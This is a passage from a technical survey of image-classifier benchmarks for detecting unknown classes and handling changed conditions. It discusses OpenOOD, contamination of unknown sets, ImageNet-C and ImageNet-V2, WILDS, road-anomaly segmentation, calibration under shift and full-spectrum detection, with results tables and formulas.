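| CIFAR-50/50 | 50 | 50 | 18.4% | 29.3% |
| TinyImageNet-20/180 | 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 68.4% |

Openness depends on the number of classes, not on how similar they are. Holding back four kinds of animal gives the same value as holding back four kinds of vehicle. Splitting handwritten digits into six known and four unknown classes gives the same openness as CIFAR-6/4, although the images are very different. The measure is useful for making one test progressively more open, but it cannot show which of two different tests is harder.

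### Pairing different datasets

Most OOD detection benchmarks keep the whole training dataset and take the unknown images from a different dataset. For example, a tester might train a classifier on CIFAR-10 and then show it images of house numbers from SVHN. This approach works with standard classifiers and any number of classes.

Two datasets usually differ in more than their classes. The house numbers differ from the CIFAR-10 photographs in colour, framing and sharpness, and a detector that reacts only to those differences will score well without recognising that the class is new. It might then accept a sharp, well-framed photograph of a raccoon as a known class. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular sets of resized images because resizing had left artefacts that made detection trivial.

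The pairings also became too easy, and researchers chose them inconsistently. Yang and colleagues noted that scores on some tests exceeded 99%, so a further gain of 0.2 points meant little. They also noted that some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well. Zhang and colleagues charted the tests in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent set of pairings.

### Choosing unknown classes by semantic distance

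In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) tried to combine the strengths of both designs. Their Semantic Shift Benchmark keeps the image style similar and controls how close the unknown classes are in meaning to the known ones.

For ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues treated the 1,000 standard classes as known and looked for unknown ones in ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection from which the 1,000 come. Both use categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree, with "dog" below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". The distance between two classes is the length of the path between them in this tree. Vaze and colleagues ranked the candidates by their total distance from the known classes, then put close ones in a hard test set and distant ones in an easy set.

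The benchmark also covers birds, cars and aircraft, where the differences between classes are much finer. For birds, the builders compared recorded attributes such as the shape of the bill. An unknown species that shares most of its attributes with a known one goes into the hard set.

Distance in WordNet is only a rough guide to how difficult a class is for a classifier. Closely related animals can look quite different, and a toy may look almost the same as the animal it represents even though the two are far apart in WordNet. Still, ranking classes by this distance gives the builders a reason for calling a class hard that does not depend on any detector's results.

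### Removing known objects from the unknown set

Classes in different datasets often overlap. Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, includes animals and vehicles that CIFAR-10 also covers. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 of its 10,000 test images, about 12%, before using it as an unknown set for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues had given the figure as 1,207. For CIFAR-100, which has more classes that can overlap, the first version of the benchmark excluded 2,502 images.

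A simple calculation shows how much such images matter. Suppose a share $c$ of the "unknown" images really show known classes, and the detector gives them the same range of scores as other known images. Comparing one of them with a known image is then a coin toss, so

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-c)\times\text{true AUROC} + \tfrac{1}{2}c$$

With 12% contamination, a perfect detector would score 94%. With 50%, it would score 75%, and a true ten-point gap between two detectors would shrink to five points. The test also credits a detector for wrongly flagging a clearly visible dog as unknown if the dog is in the "unknown" set.

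Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*, inspected images from the sets that researchers commonly used as unknowns for ImageNet-1K. In some sets, more than half of the images contained an object from one of the 1,000 known classes. Test sets from open-set recognition had the same problem.

Comparing class names cannot catch all of these cases, because a label usually describes only one thing in a photograph. ImageNet-1K has no kitchen class, so a picture labelled "kitchen" can pass a check of names even if it shows a refrigerator, which is an ImageNet-1K class. A classifier that confidently answers "refrigerator" is right, but the benchmark counts its confidence as a failure.

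Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built a new set, NINCO, and checked every image by hand for known objects. Checking by hand keeps a set small, and NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, compared with 49,000 images in 980 classes in the Semantic Shift Benchmark's hard ImageNet set (called SSB-hard in OpenOOD).

Detection methods also score lower on SSB-hard than on NINCO. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on two networks and found this gap in every case. SSB-hard's classes are closer to the known ones by design, which probably explains much of the gap. Known objects hidden in its images could also lower the scores, and AUROC alone cannot separate the two causes.

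### Keeping tuning data apart from test data

Many detection methods have settings that developers must choose, such as how many of the network's internal signals to ignore. Several early papers report results from settings chosen using the test images. These results are too optimistic because a developer does not know in advance which unknown inputs a system will receive.

OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside separate images for tuning. For CIFAR-10, it uses 1,000 known images from the test set and 1,000 unknown images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in the final test. For ImageNet-1K, it uses 5,000 known images and 1,763 unknown images from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. The rest of OpenImage-O is one of the test sets, so developers still tune on images from the same source as some of the test images.

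A more serious leak can occur when methods train on outliers (example images of unknown classes). In the first version of OpenOOD, some training outliers belonged to the same classes as the test outliers. If the training outliers include raccoons labelled as "unknown" and the test includes more raccoons, the system only has to recognise a class it has already seen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that this had silently turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

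To fix the fault, they took the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and used WordNet to remove 203 related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The remaining 597 classes became the training outliers for both CIFAR tests. They provided none for ImageNet-1K because they found it hard to collect images that would not overlap with the test sets.

Training outliers can resemble test outliers even when their class names differ. Outlier Exposure, which trains on these outliers, had the highest near-OOD score on CIFAR-100, an AUROC of 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the resemblance between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On the far-OOD sets, which look quite different, several methods trained without outliers did better. The 88.3% therefore probably overstates how well Outlier Exposure would handle unknown inputs unlike its training outliers.

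### Grouping the unknown images by difficulty

OpenOOD v1.5 reports separate averages for near-OOD and far-OOD images. The table shows its sets for each group of known classes.

| Known classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
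| ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist (nature photographs), Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by content, with near-OOD images showing single objects, as CIFAR-10 does, and far-OOD images showing digits, patterns or scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from the same parent collection, so there is little covariate shift between them, which is the main advantage of splitting one dataset.

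Deciding which unknown classes are close to the known ones is much harder when there are 1,000 known classes. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues labeled the sets on which detectors scored lower as near-OOD. Near-OOD images on ImageNet are therefore harder partly by definition, and a new type of detector might score lower on a different group.

The groups also changed between versions. In 2022, the far-OOD group for ImageNet consisted of Textures, MNIST and SVHN. It did not include iNaturalist or OpenImage-O, which are both far-OOD in version 1.5. Near-OOD scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though the benchmark and the known classes have the same names.

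### What OpenOOD found in 2023

Most of the methods are post-hoc, meaning they change only how a trained classifier computes its confidence score. The table shows three of them. The softmax baseline is Hendrycks and Gimpel's score. KNN measures how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours among the training images, using the network's internal activations as coordinates. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer, adjusts the rest and then computes a score. All values are AUROC.

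| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method was best on every benchmark. KNN had the best near-OOD score of any post-hoc method on CIFAR-10 but fell below the baseline on ImageNet-1K. ASH fell below the baseline on CIFAR-10 but was the best post-hoc method for ImageNet-1K at the time, so a researcher who tested only on CIFAR-10 would probably have abandoned it.

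Methods that change how the network is trained did well on the small datasets. One of them, which also teaches the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, reached 92.7% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, methods that change training generally did no better than post-hoc ones. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the training methods might need larger networks or longer training.

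On ImageNet-1K, ASH improved on the baseline by more than ten points for far-OOD images but by only two for near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data. Their best near-OOD result, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

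Later work has raised far-OOD scores slightly, but near-OOD images remain difficult. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) collects results from the OpenOOD leaderboard, including those of SCALE, a method related to ASH that multiplies the activations by a common factor instead of removing any. It also tests its own method, which combines an ordinary classifier with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web.

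In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Mondal, Xie and colleagues derived a rule, PLF, for reshaping each activation. SAID, a method by Karmacharya and colleagues (2026), compares activations from several layers with the average pattern for the predicted class. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet-1K, and the SAID figures are averages of the results for each test set.

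| Method | Source | Classifier | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| SCALE | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| COOkeD | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | ResNet-50 and CLIP | 81.7% | 95.2% |
| PLF | Mondal and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 96.2% |
| SAID | Karmacharya and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 80.0% | 94.9% |

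None of these near-OOD results exceeds the 82.2% that ASH and AugMix reached in 2023. One leaderboard entry, CombOOD, is far above the rest, with 95.2% on near-OOD images and 90.2% on far-OOD ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues left it out of their wider tests because of problems with its implementation. A higher score on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones is unusual, so the result needs independent confirmation.

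Whether a method counts as the state of the art depends on which methods it is compared with and how the results are averaged. Mondal and colleagues ranked PLF first on ImageNet-1K among the post-hoc methods they compared, but they did not include SCALE. They also ranked the methods by their average over all five test sets, three of which are far-OOD. PLF leads ASH on that average, 89.0% to 88.7%, but the two are level on near-OOD images.

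An AUROC of about 80% can also sound better than it is. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, SAID still accepted 84% of the unknown images in SSB-hard. A user who set it to raise few false alarms on known images would get very little protection against closely related unknown classes.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of method. OpenOOD's leaderboard results for ImageNet-1K mostly use ResNet-50, an older design. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested the SCALE method on other networks too. Its average AUROC over near- and far-OOD sets was 90.4% with ResNet-50 and 68.6% with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. One version of ASH, another method, fell to 22.7% with the transformer, meaning it usually ranked unknown images as more familiar than known ones.

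They traced the problem to a step in the calculation. SCALE adds up all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to get $Q$, adds up only the largest ones to get $Q_p$, and multiplies every activation by

$$e^{Q/Q_p}$$

In ResNet-50, these activations cannot be negative, so $Q$ is always at least as large as $Q_p$. In many newer networks they can be negative. $Q$ may then be close to zero or negative, and the factor no longer measures what its designers intended. Eight of the ten high-accuracy ImageNet classifiers that Guglielmo and Masana listed allow negative activations.

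The paper's own method, RAS, avoids the ratio. It sorts an image's activations by size and replaces each with the average value for that rank among known images, so the largest activation becomes the average largest value. RAS scored 86.6% with ResNet-50, below SCALE, and 81.5% with ViT-B/16, a transformer, above SCALE. A developer who chose between the two methods using the ResNet-50 results would have picked the weaker one for ViT-B/16.

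### Whether a good classifier is enough

Vaze and colleagues also asked whether special detection methods are needed. They found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were better at detecting unknown ones. This held across training methods, network designs and datasets up to the size of ImageNet.

They then tested the idea by improving an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied training images and other standard techniques. As its confidence score, they used the maximum logit, the largest raw class score before the softmax. This classifier matched or beat the best specialised methods on several benchmarks. When they gave a leading specialised method the same training improvements, it was only marginally better than the classifier. The differences on the Semantic Shift Benchmark were also negligible.

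The claim is plausible because a classifier has to learn fine details to tell similar known classes apart. The details that separate a husky from a wolf may also help it recognize that a raccoon is neither.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' results support it. They compared seven ways of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. With the softmax baseline, the least accurate version had the lowest near-OOD AUROC (75.8%, with 74.7% accuracy) and the most accurate version had the highest (77.5%, with 77.6% accuracy). But they found no noticeable improvement in detection with two transformers whose accuracies were above 81%, about five points higher than the standard ResNet-50's.

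Guglielmo and Masana's figures test the claim harder because they cover a wider range of networks. The table compares RAS with the energy score, $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which combines all the raw class scores and usually behaves much like the maximum logit.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-1K | AUROC, energy score | AUROC, RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 84.0% | 86.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.8% | 76.8% | 83.8% |
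| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 69.4% | 83.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7% | 59.4% | 84.9% |

With the energy score, detection gets worse with each increase in accuracy. Karmacharya and colleagues found the same pattern using the maximum logit score and the SSB-hard test set, both proposed by Vaze and colleagues. AUROC was 72.5% with ResNet-50 and 64.2% with ViT-B/16.

Choosing the most accurate classifier does not guarantee the best detector. The networks also differ in design and training, so these figures do not show that accuracy itself does harm. RAS changes the activations before computing the same energy score, and this raises ConvNeXt-B's result by 25 points. The gain suggests that the network already contained much of the information needed to recognise unknown images, but the plain energy score did not use it.

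Zhang and colleagues had suspected something similar, since most post-hoc methods were designed around ResNets. The claim is best supported as advice for improving one type of classifier. Even then, the choice of score matters, because with the same ResNet-50, the post-hoc methods they tested produced near-OOD results ranging from 50% to 78%.

### Finding unexpected objects on a road

A car's camera may show an ordinary street with one unknown object, such as a box fallen from a lorry. A single label for the whole picture is of little use here, so driving systems use semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "road", "car" or "person" to every pixel. The benchmark must then test whether the system flags the box's pixels as unknown.

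In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2021) built such tests in two ways. Both take their known classes from Cityscapes, a dataset of labelled street scenes. One uses real photographs of small objects that researchers had placed on roads. The other pastes objects into Cityscapes images, which makes new objects easy to add but may leave visual traces that a detector can learn to spot. For part of the benchmark, the team planned to keep adding objects from the web so that developers could not tune their methods to a fixed set. Blum and colleagues concluded that the methods of the time were far from solving the problem, even in ordinary driving scenes.

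*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses real photographs and separates two tasks. In RoadAnomaly21, the unknown object can be anywhere in the picture, such as an animal beside the road. In RoadObstacle21, the system must find anything lying on the road surface ahead, and only that area counts. Pixels that are ambiguous or outside the area of interest are labeled separately and not scored.

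Unknown pixels can be extremely rare in these tests. A 40-by-40-pixel box fills less than 0.1% of a 2,048-by-1,024-pixel image. A detector with a false positive rate of only 1% would still flag about 21,000 ordinary pixels, compared with at most 1,600 in the box. Both benchmarks therefore report average precision as well as FPR@95.

Counting pixels also favours large objects. Suppose one image shows a zebra that covers 100,000 pixels and another shows a brick that covers 400. A detector that finds all of the zebra and none of the brick finds 99.6% of the unknown pixels but only one of the two objects. Chan and colleagues therefore added measures that count objects. They compare each connected group of flagged pixels with the true outline of an object and count the object as found if the two overlap enough. These measures give the brick as much weight as the zebra, although hitting the brick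 may do less damage to a car.

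## How benchmarks for changed conditions are built

Under covariate shift, a system should still give the right label, or at least lower its confidence when it can't. Testing this requires images that differ from the training data but still have valid labels. Benchmark builders get them by damaging existing images, re-collecting a test set from scratch, or holding back data from a real source such as a hospital.

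### Damaging images on purpose

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of damage to the ImageNet validation images, including camera noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of the test. The original labels still apply, and because the underlying photographs are the same, any extra errors come from the damage.

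Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For classifier $f$ and corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better.

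A classifier can get a good mCE just by making few errors to begin with. To measure how much it declines, a second formula subtracts the error rate on undamaged images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Suppose AlexNet's error rate rises from 44% on clear photographs to an average of 80% in fog, while a newer network's rises from 24% to 62%. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or 78%, so it is the better choice in fog. Its relative corruption error is 38/36, or 106%, so fog reduces its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's.

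In the 2019 results, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, much better than AlexNet's, but by the relative measure, robustness itself did not appear to have improved between the two designs and may have declined. The gains were also uneven, with ResNet-50's corruption error at 57% for brightness and 89% for blur resembling frosted glass.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the image corruptions in their test, but allow training on other distortions. Earlier studies had found that training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types, so a network trained on those corruptions could score well and still fail on new ones.

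ImageNet-C covers only the corruptions its builders chose to simulate. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it has no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects. Severe corruption may also hide the object so well that nobody could recover the label. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but mean corruption error (mCE) gives all 15 types equal weight. The operator of a camera on a foggy coast would need an average that gives fog more weight.

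A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures consistency. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames with tiny changes, such as the picture sliding sideways by one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted label changes. For $K$ sequences of $T$ steps each, it is

$$\text{flip probability} = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_{k,t} \ne \hat{y}_{k,t-1}\big]$$

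where $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ is the label predicted after step $t$ of sequence $k$, and step 0 is the unchanged photograph. (For random noise, the test compares each frame with the clean image instead.) If the label changes at 6 of 30 steps, the flip probability is 20%. The formula does not use the correct label, so a classifier that calls a dog "frog" in every frame gets a perfect score. It needs to be read together with accuracy.

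### Collecting the test set again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid any deliberate change. To build ImageNet-V2, they repeated the steps that had produced the original ImageNet validation set. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid workers the same labelling task. They then tested existing classifiers on 10,000 of the new images.

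Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. On top-5 accuracy, which only requires the correct label to be among the classifier's five best guesses, the best model's drop was equal to about five years of progress.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error rate into three parts:

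$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the rates we would measure with unlimited data from the same two sources. The last part comes from chance in which new images were drawn. With 10,000 images, it should rarely exceed one percentage point.

The first part would be large if developers had tuned their models to the old test set over the years. In that case, newer models should have lost the most, since they had gone through the most tuning. They actually lost slightly less. A straight line fits the results well:

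$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

Each point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The remaining explanation for the drop in accuracy is a real difference between the sources of the two tests. Recht and colleagues recovered the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new candidate images, so the drop probably came from small differences in how people selected them.

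Repeating a benchmark's original data collection procedure keeps the source, the period and the labelling instructions nearly constant. It shows how far accuracy can fall without any intended change. But the test has no levels of severity, and it cannot show how a system would perform with a new camera or in bad weather.

### Splitting by hospital, camera or region

The ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) reflect changes that occur in practice. In most of them, the test data come from sources absent from training. In one, a classifier learns to detect tumours in small patches of tissue from three hospitals' slides and is tested on slides from another hospital. In a second, classifiers are tested on photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras not used in training. A third tests classifiers of satellite images on later years and compares their performance across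 regions of the world.

On the tissue images, models with standard training were 93.2% accurate on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% accurate on patches from the test hospital. Accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of about six percentage points across training runs that differed only in their random starting points.

This design uses real changes, so nobody has to guess what they look like, but many things change at once. A new hospital may have different stains, scanners and patients, and the benchmark doesn't show which of them caused the errors. The mix of labels can change too, since each camera records its own mix of species, so the shift is rarely a pure covariate shift. A single test hospital is also a small sample of hospitals.

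The new source may be harder for any system. To check for this, Koh and colleagues recommend training a second model, where the data allow it, on data that include the test source and comparing the two models on the same test images. If both do badly, the images are hard, but if only the first does, the shift is the cause.

### Measuring confidence as the shift grows

All three designs can be used to measure only accuracy, but they also test how a system fails if the tester records its confidence. Suppose two classifiers are both 90% accurate on sharp photographs and 40% accurate on the most blurred ones. The first classifier's average confidence falls from 91% on the sharp photographs to 45% on the most blurred ones, while the second's stays at 85%. A user could therefore tell from the confidence scores that the first classifier had become less reliable, but would get no such warning from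 the second.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) ran this test on a large scale. They trained networks on ordinary data, then gradually shifted the test data by rotating handwritten digits and adding corruptions like those in ImageNet-C to photographs. At each step they measured accuracy, calibration and the Brier score. They also ran tests with text and advertising data, and with inputs from classes absent from training.

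One of the methods they compared was temperature scaling, which divides the raw class scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the label. Developers choose $T$ on held-out data from the training source, so it corrects the amount of overconfidence found there. This correction worked well on unshifted data but much less well as the shift grew.

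Another method, the ensemble, averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. On unfamiliar images, the networks' predictions tend to differ, which lowers the averaged confidence. Ensembles did best on most of the tests, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. But every method, including ensembles, became less reliable as the shift grew. Good calibration on the ordinary test set did not predict good calibration after the shift.

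These results come from networks of 2019. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that newer designs, particularly those without the convolution layers used in ResNets, were better calibrated and lost less calibration under shift. Researchers therefore have to measure this loss again for each new type of network.

*Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to real changes in three industrial tasks. A weather model forecasts for climates missing from its training data, a translation system trained largely on formal text translates informal Reddit posts, and a third model predicts the movement of vehicles in new cities and in rain or snow. Errors in these tasks vary in size, as when a forecast is wrong by one degree or by nine.

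Malinin and colleagues scored accuracy and uncertainty together with an error-retention curve. The tester sorts the predictions by uncertainty, then replaces the most uncertain ones with the correct answers, as if a perfect expert had taken over those cases. The curve plots the average error over the whole dataset against the share of predictions retained:

$$\text{error}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{retained}} e_i$$

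Here $r$ is the share retained and $e_i$ is the error of prediction $i$. Suppose five forecasts are wrong by 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 degrees, an average of 3. If the system is most uncertain about the last one, handing it over cuts the average to 1.2 degrees. If it is most uncertain about a forecast that is off by 1 degree, the average falls only to 2.8. The area under the curve improves when the predictions get better and when the system is more uncertain about its worst predictions.

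The sum is divided by all $N$ cases, including those handed over. When answers are either right or wrong, this is the generalised risk that Traub and colleagues proposed for classifiers three years later, and the area is their AUGRC. Ensembles again generally did better than single models in the baseline experiments for *Shifts*. A second version in 2022 added brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis and data on the power consumption of cargo ships.

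### Accepting the blurred dog and rejecting the raccoon

A system in use will meet both kinds of shift, and they call for opposite responses. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should aim to reduce the risk from both at once, by classifying more altered inputs of known classes correctly and by rejecting inputs from unknown classes. A detector that flags anything unusual doesn't meet this aim, because it also flags altered inputs that the system should classify.

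Full-spectrum detection tests for that fault. It uses the same unknown images as OpenOOD's standard tests but adds altered images to the known set. Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 images drawn evenly from ImageNet-C's 75 versions, all of ImageNet-V2, and all of ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons. The detector should give all of these higher confidence scores than the unknown images.

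Most of the detectors Zhang and colleagues tested lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. The table gives results for three of them. GradNorm computes its score from the network's gradients, and SHE compares an image's internal activations with stored patterns for the known classes.

| Method | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
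|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

The averages hide how badly the altered images do. The full-spectrum known set has 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 altered ones, of which ImageNet-R supplies 30,000. AUROC over a mixed set is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts, so for the softmax baseline

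$$60.8\% \approx 0.47 \times 76.0\% + 0.53 \times a$$

which gives $a \approx 47\%$ for the altered images alone. The baseline ranks an altered image of a known class slightly below a closely related unknown one more often than not, which is no better than a coin toss.

MOS, which sorts classes into broad groups and then looks for the exact class within a group, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training on randomly altered images also helped. Combining SHE with AugMix gave the best near-OOD result, 69.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels, with a simple classifier added on top. This combination beat an ordinary classifier with the same type of network in every detection test, including the full-spectrum ones.

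Progress since then has been modest. In 2026, Guglielmo and Masana published full-spectrum results for more than 20 detectors, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets. On ImageNet-1K, the energy score detector fell from 84.0% in the standard test to 66.7% in the full-spectrum test, and their own method, RAS, fell from 86.6% to 70.3%. ASH did best in the full-spectrum test, with 76.3%. On ImageNet-200, the energy score detector fell much further, from 87.5% to 59.0%. With unknown images from SSB-hard, the set of closely related classes, 15 of the 23 entries on ImageNet-200 scored below 50%.

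The score probably falls further on ImageNet-200 because ImageNet-R covers the same 200 classes, so all of its images go into a much smaller known set and make up most of it. A full-spectrum score depends heavily on the share of altered images, and the benchmark's share is a choice, not an estimate of what users will encounter. If only 10% of the known images were altered, with the same mix of alterations, the softmax baseline would score about 73% on near-OOD images instead of 61%.

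Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer a reason the task is hard. Most detectors reduce an image to a single number. If a corrupted image of a dog and an image of a butterfly both score 0.3, no threshold can separate them. The researchers prove that for almost any such score, different kinds of shift can produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

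Their experiments suggest that this happens with ordinary test data. They took five sets of images that differed from an ImageNet network's training data, including corrupted photographs and handwritten digits, and trained a small classifier to tell from a detector's score which set an image came from. With the energy score, the classifier was right 23% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Combining the scores of all the detectors they tested raised this to 34%. Their own method, DISC, reached 62%. DISC adds noise to an image, removes it with a generative model, and measures how the result differs from the original, in several ways and at several noise levels.

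The proof shows that any single score must confuse some kinds of shift, but these need not be the kinds that full-spectrum detection has to distinguish. A score that responded only to the object's class would separate blurred dogs from raccoons. DISC also has limits, since it needs more computation than ordinary detectors and the 62% comes from a classifier that had seen labelled examples of each type of shift.

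Researchers also disagree about whether a detector is wrong to flag an altered image. Zhang and colleagues consider it a fault because a person would still recognise the dog, and because a flagged image usually gets no answer. But the classifier's accuracy in the full-spectrum test is only 54%, compared with 76% on ordinary images. When the classifier labels a blurred dog "frog", flagging the image prevents a silent failure, yet the benchmark counts the flag as a mistake. FD-Shifts, the benchmark Jaeger and colleagues used in their 2022 comparison, instead rewards a system for flagging wrong labels, whatever caused them.

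### When accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found on ImageNet-V2 turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many classifiers before and after a range of shifts. They plotted accuracy on a probit scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%, and the results often fell close to a line:

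$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{after}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{before}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the shift. The pattern held for new versions of ImageNet and for the wildlife cameras and satellite images in WILDS. It was weaker for the tissue slides and for some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10. In the paper's mathematical model, the line holds if the shift scales the random variation in the inputs equally in all directions, but it can break if the variation changes more in some directions than in others.

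When the line holds, a developer can choose between models using the ordinary test set, because the model that is more accurate there will probably also be more accurate after the shift. The developer still needs the shifted test to measure the drop in accuracy. The line also describes only accuracy, so the more accurate model may not lower its confidence when it should.

In 2025, Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues argued that a benchmark with this pattern is the wrong tool for testing whether a model relies on spurious cues, which are features that go with the right label in the training data but not everywhere else. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes their example, a set of chest X-rays used to train a model to recognise a collapsed lung. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert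 to treat it after diagnosis. A model could learn to rely on the tube and miss patients not yet treated.

Whether a benchmark exposes this fault depends on how it changes the cue. Suppose half the patients in each test have a collapsed lung. One model uses the appearance of the lung and is right 80% of the time in every test, while the other relies only on whether a tube is present.

| Test data | Accuracy of the model that looks at the lung | Accuracy of the model that looks for a tube |
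|---|---|---|
| The original hospital | 80% | 90% |
| A second hospital, where most patients have been treated | 80% | 88% |
| Patients who have not been treated yet | 80% | 50% |

The second hospital is a real change in where the data comes from, but the tube is almost as informative there as before. The model that relies on the tube ranks first both before and after the shift, as accuracy on the line would predict, and a developer who relied on this benchmark would choose it. The ranking reverses only in the last test, on untreated patients. They have no tubes, so the same model classifies them all as healthy and misses every collapsed lung.

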